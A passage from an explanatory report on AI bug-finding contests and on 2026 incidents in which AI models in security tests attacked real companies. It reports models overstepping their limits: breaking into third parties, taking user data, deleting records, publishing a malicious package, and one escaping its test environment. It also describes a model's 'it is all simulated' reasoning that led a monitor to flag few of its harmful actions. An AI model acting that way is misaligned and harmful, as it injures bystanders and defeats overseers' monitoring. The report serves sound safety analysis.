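This may be why some faults were much easier to explain than others. Shellphish could trace Mechanical Phish's failure on one group of challenges to a single leftover line of code, which was still in the program after the final. A fault that depends on a full disk, the order of two events or a model's answer may leave no evidence unless the system recorded it at the time. Mechanical Phish's unexplained scheduling problems may have been faults of this kind.

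Successes could be just as hard to explain. In five of the seven 2025 systems, language models passed their attempted proofs, including failed ones, to the fuzzers. In three, the fuzzers also sent results back to the models. If a model writes an input that almost triggers a flaw and a fuzzer then changes one byte, the fuzzer produces the proof, but perhaps neither could have produced it alone. Crediting only the fuzzer could therefore leave out the model's contribution, and Brumley's breakdown of the bugs Mayhem found has the same weakness.

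Comparing whole systems gives some evidence of which techniques helped. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain searched for flaws mostly with basic fuzzing and language models. Each found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed in the laboratory, so the language models probably account for much of their success. Atlantis and BugBuster also used directed fuzzing, which steers the search towards chosen code, such as a recent change. In the challenges based on a code change, Zhang and colleagues found no flaw that only these two systems had discovered. This suggests that directed fuzzing added little, but the systems differed in too many other ways to be sure.

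A better answer would come from an *ablation study*, in which researchers remove one technique at a time and run the system again to see what changes. Zhang and colleagues did not attempt one because the systems were too large, too different from each other and too expensive to run. They recommend that future contests record intermediate results, the systems' decisions and the state of their machines. They also suggest that organisers enter a simple system of their own for comparison.

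### Running the released systems again

All seven teams published their code, so in principle anyone could repeat the final, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that more than half a year later the systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams". Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage in Microsoft's cloud, and requested more machines there as it ran. The contest's cloud environment no longer exists. The quoted description is a little too harsh on some of the other systems, since Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had standalone versions by then and Artiphishell had a guide to running it locally.

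Chin and colleagues built a common platform for such systems and moved Atlantis's three bug-finding systems onto it. Moving each one took one person between one and just over four days. They then ran the result on eight open-source projects of 3,000 to almost two million lines of code. Each project got up to 24 hours on 16 processor cores and a model budget of $50. The runs found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. When they wrote the paper, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded to the other six.

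These results are good evidence that Atlantis's methods for finding bugs work outside the contest and on much cheaper equipment. They are weak evidence of whether Atlantis would run reliably for days without help, because the researchers replaced the software that had distributed work across the cloud, and the software that failed in the final was mostly of this kind. They also left out some components, including the one that combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which had contributed only 1.7 percent of Atlantis's results. Nobody knows how many bugs the eight projects contain, so no percentage can be calculated to compare with the final's 86 percent.

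The move also revealed assumptions that had gone unnoticed in the contest. The bug-finding systems relied on particular tool versions and a fixed folder layout, and Chin and colleagues report that these assumptions "frequently broke" on other projects. The researchers included members of Team Atlanta, who already knew the code, so an outside group might have needed much longer.

Repeated runs would also show how much of the final ranking was due to chance. Fuzzers make random choices, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. Chin and colleagues warn that this affects both the bugs a system finds and the patches it writes, but they do not report how much their results varied between runs. In the final, each system ran once. A single flaw that a system proved, patched and bundled was worth up to 12 points, more than the 8.7 that separated Buttercup from RoboDuck,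 so second and third place could easily have been reversed. Atlantis led by 173 points, the value of at least 14 such flaws.

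## How much do these contests tell us about autonomous attacks on real networks?

The contests are good evidence that machines can find flaws without help, and the 2016 final showed that they can also exploit some of them. But the contests tested none of the other things a real attacker has to do: choose a target, reach it, perhaps move on to other machines, and decide when to stop. In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real organisations during security tests, which provided some unplanned evidence about these steps.

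### What the arenas left out

DARPA designed the 2016 arena so that an attack could not spread beyond it. *CGC*, DARPA's summary of the contest, describes custom software on a purpose-built, air-gapped network, one with no connection to any other. The organisers relayed every exploit, and DECREE restricted programs so tightly that a successful attacker captured a flag but gained no foothold for reaching a second machine.

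A system could not pick a forbidden target, because the rules allowed it to attack any of its six rivals. The rivals all ran copies of the same programs, and the system could download the version each one was running, whereas a real attacker often has to work out what software a target uses.

In the 2025 contest, systems earned points for crashing copies of programs on their own machines and did not attack anyone else's. Few crashes lead to a break-in. Brumley reports that in a study outside the contest, Mayhem examined 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and found 13,875 new bugs, but produced only 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command line. He does not say how many of these an outsider could have used over a network.

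| | 2016 final | 2025 final | A real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Six rival systems | None | Defenders the attacker may know nothing about |
| Choice of target | Any rival, always allowed | None | Open, and possibly wrong |
| Route to the target | Through the organisers | None | The attacker has to find one |
| Spread to other machines | Blocked by design | None | Possible |
| Bystanders | None on the network | None on the network | Anyone who shares software or a connection with the target |

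### Brittle machines or early prototypes?

The policy debate about autonomous cyber operations is older than the 2016 final. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), drew on a meeting of experts in November 2015, nine months before the final. Legal writing has since cited Mayhem as an example of a system that can patch its own side's flaws and exploit an adversary's. Mayhem could do both in the contest, but there its adversaries were running programs that the organisers had also given to Mayhem.

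Paul Scharre, who worked at the Pentagon and wrote *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, raises the possibility of a "flash war" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Automated share trading has caused flash crashes, in which prices collapsed faster than people could respond. Scharre asks whether military systems could escalate a conflict in the same way.

The 2016 final pitted machines against machines, but it can't tell us how autonomous attacks would unfold on real networks. DARPA set the timing of the rounds, so even a system that detected an attack within a millisecond had to wait for a later round to respond. Systems also couldn't escalate, because a program's security score fell by the same amount no matter how many rivals exploited it.

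The final gives more support to the view that such systems are brittle. Mayhem was inactive for much of the second half, and Mechanical Phish withdrew all its patches at once because of measurements that were probably wrong. An army that had seen this would hesitate to deploy either system on a live network.

The usual reply is that these systems were prototypes built for a single event, and that prototypes improve. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives a reason to expect quick improvement in this field. Cyberspace is already digital, so developers can easily generate useful data from normal operations, experiments, or systems playing against themselves.

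By 2025, the reply looked half right. That year's systems repaired large, real code bases, which the 2016 systems could not have done. But three of the seven stopped scoring long before the contest ended, and better analysis had not led to better scheduling or disk management.

Both sides of this argument overlook the operators. DARPA's rules kept ForAllSecure from restarting Mayhem, but someone using it for a real attack would have restarted it. The contests therefore make a crash look more serious than it would be in a real attack, unless the system is running where its operators can't reach it. On a real network, a fault that leaves the system running but attacking the wrong target is more dangerous, and neither contest could produce one.

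### What happened to the real flaws found in 2025

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge did find zero-days in real software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) to handle them, and OSTIF had the security firm Ada Logics check each one before anyone contacted the maintainers. *Hack to the Future* reports that Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates. Its author, Woeste, works for OSTIF, so this is the organisation's account of its own work. Her figure is higher than the 25 that Zhang and colleagues count and the 18 that DARPA first announced, and none of the three sources explains the difference.

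Some reproducible flaws didn't count as security flaws because they lay outside the project's *threat model*, its statement of which dangers it tries to protect users from. Under Apache POI's threat model, users should expect any type of exception when the library processes a document, so an exception alone isn't a security flaw there. A system that only checks whether the program crashes can't make this distinction, because it depends on the project's documentation. Woeste suggests that future systems should check their findings against such documents.

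OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the other flaws, though the project had not fixed it. Some projects changed their code and removed a flaw before Ada Logics had reproduced it. Woeste thinks these projects had probably found the same bugs themselves, using harnesses the teams had already sent them. She does not say how many of the 27 fell into each group, and 27 is the number of flaws reproduced, not the number that maintainers accepted as security flaws.

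The teams' later work provides better acceptance figures. According to Woeste, FuzzingBrain has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them (69 percent), and 36 have a fix. Team Atlanta, using the OSS-CRS platform, has found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Maintainers have fixed nine of these and confirmed another eight, which together make up 68 percent. 42-b3yond-6ug reports 22 vulnerabilities, including 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, but Woeste gives no acceptance figures for these.

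The remaining third are not necessarily false alarms, since volunteer maintainers can take months to answer. The figures also don't measure what a system would achieve alone. OpenSSF and OSTIF still want people to check reports before maintainers see them, partly because low-quality reports already take up much of maintainers' time. But the figures show that these systems can find flaws in software nobody prepared for a contest. An attacker could use the same ability, but would still need to turn a flaw into a working attack and find someone running the software.

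### AI in real attacks

Criminals and spies can now automate part of this work without a contest system. Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic had stopped what the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run predominantly by AI. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving from early experiments with generative models to using them on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists cyber operations among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

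These reports are stronger evidence than either contest that AI is useful to attackers on real networks, but weaker evidence about autonomy, because people with hostile aims set the models to work. The reports also cover only the operations that the two companies detected.

### The security tests that reached real companies

Several accidents in 2026 resemble the contests more closely. The models were playing capture the flag, and in Anthropic's cases no person intervened while they worked. Irregular, which builds such exercises for AI developers, had set up fictional companies for the models to attack. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

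*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed three cases in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth in September and analysed the first three in depth. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) reported Meta's disclosure in August, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) covered Google's in September.

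| Model | What it did outside the exercise | What it did on signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with the fictional target's name, took user data and deleted records | Continued, on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise |
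| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database | Continued, on the reasoning that everything was simulated |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
| Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems | Stopped, according to Google |
| A Meta model | Exploited a flaw in another company's service | Not disclosed |

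The misconfiguration does not explain every such incident that summer. Reuters reports that an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. But METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, found no evidence in an initial scan that any agent had hacked a third party during METR's own tests.

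### What a wrong connection revealed

The clearest addition to the contests' evidence is about how systems choose targets. Opus 4.7 treated the real company as a permitted target because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched. In the 2016 final, a system could attack anything it could reach without breaking a rule, but on the internet, assuming that any reachable target was allowed led to a real victim. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports Google's statement that Gemini also took its three targets to be within the scope of the test.

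People had made this error more likely. Irregular had given its fictional company a name that a real company already used, and none of Anthropic's prompts listed which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic later replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on how to run the tests or what safeguards the tests needed. DARPA's teams never had to settle such questions, because DARPA controlled the whole contest environment.

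Harm to bystanders was just as new. Mythos 5 had aimed its package at a fictional company, but anyone could download it from PyPI, the public repository for Python software, for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to the security company whose database the model then entered, and the model had no information about this company when it published the package. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

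These break-ins did not depend much on the skill the contests measured. Anthropic found that its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not need any complex vulnerability. A contest that counts how many difficult flaws a system can find may therefore be a poor guide to how much damage the system could do on a network with ordinary weaknesses. In OpenAI's case, however, the model did have to find an unknown flaw.

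The incidents also weaken the argument from brittleness. In each of Anthropic's runs, a single copy of the model worked actively for between about 10 and 34 hours, so the longest run was more than twice the length of the 2016 final. When one approach failed, the model tried another. It did not depend on a hand-built scheduler like the one whose crash ended Lacrosse's contest. But these are the runs that made progress, so we can't tell from them how often such agents break down.

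Models had also become more capable since the AI Cyber Challenge. Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag exercises for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Zhang and colleagues later used in their patching experiments. By the time of Mythos 5, Anthropic was testing whether a model could find new vulnerabilities.

Mythos 5 had to judge whether its environment was real, which no contest system had to do. In its written reasoning, it first concluded correctly that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic reran the model from points in the middle of the attack, editing the evidence to make it less plausible that the environment was simulated. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the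 evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the models had believed the prompt. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic had the full transcripts, whereas the DARPA investigators often lacked the logs they needed, but it still could not say with confidence what Mythos 5 had "believed".

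The model's reasoning could also mislead monitoring software. When Anthropic ran one of its automatic monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation made them look harmless. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of them.

How often a model behaves like this depends heavily on the situation. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the exercise had no solution within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of the simulated runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning because they had never combined an unsolvable hacking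 exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real.

The fact that some models stopped their attacks is less reassuring than it first appears. Anthropic's internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that the target was real, which the company took as a hopeful sign in July. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. Google has not published comparable reruns for Gemini, so nobody outside Google can tell whether Gemini would stop again.

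The simulated results also may not carry over to real networks, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might hold back on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30 percent figure to real networks and has given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.
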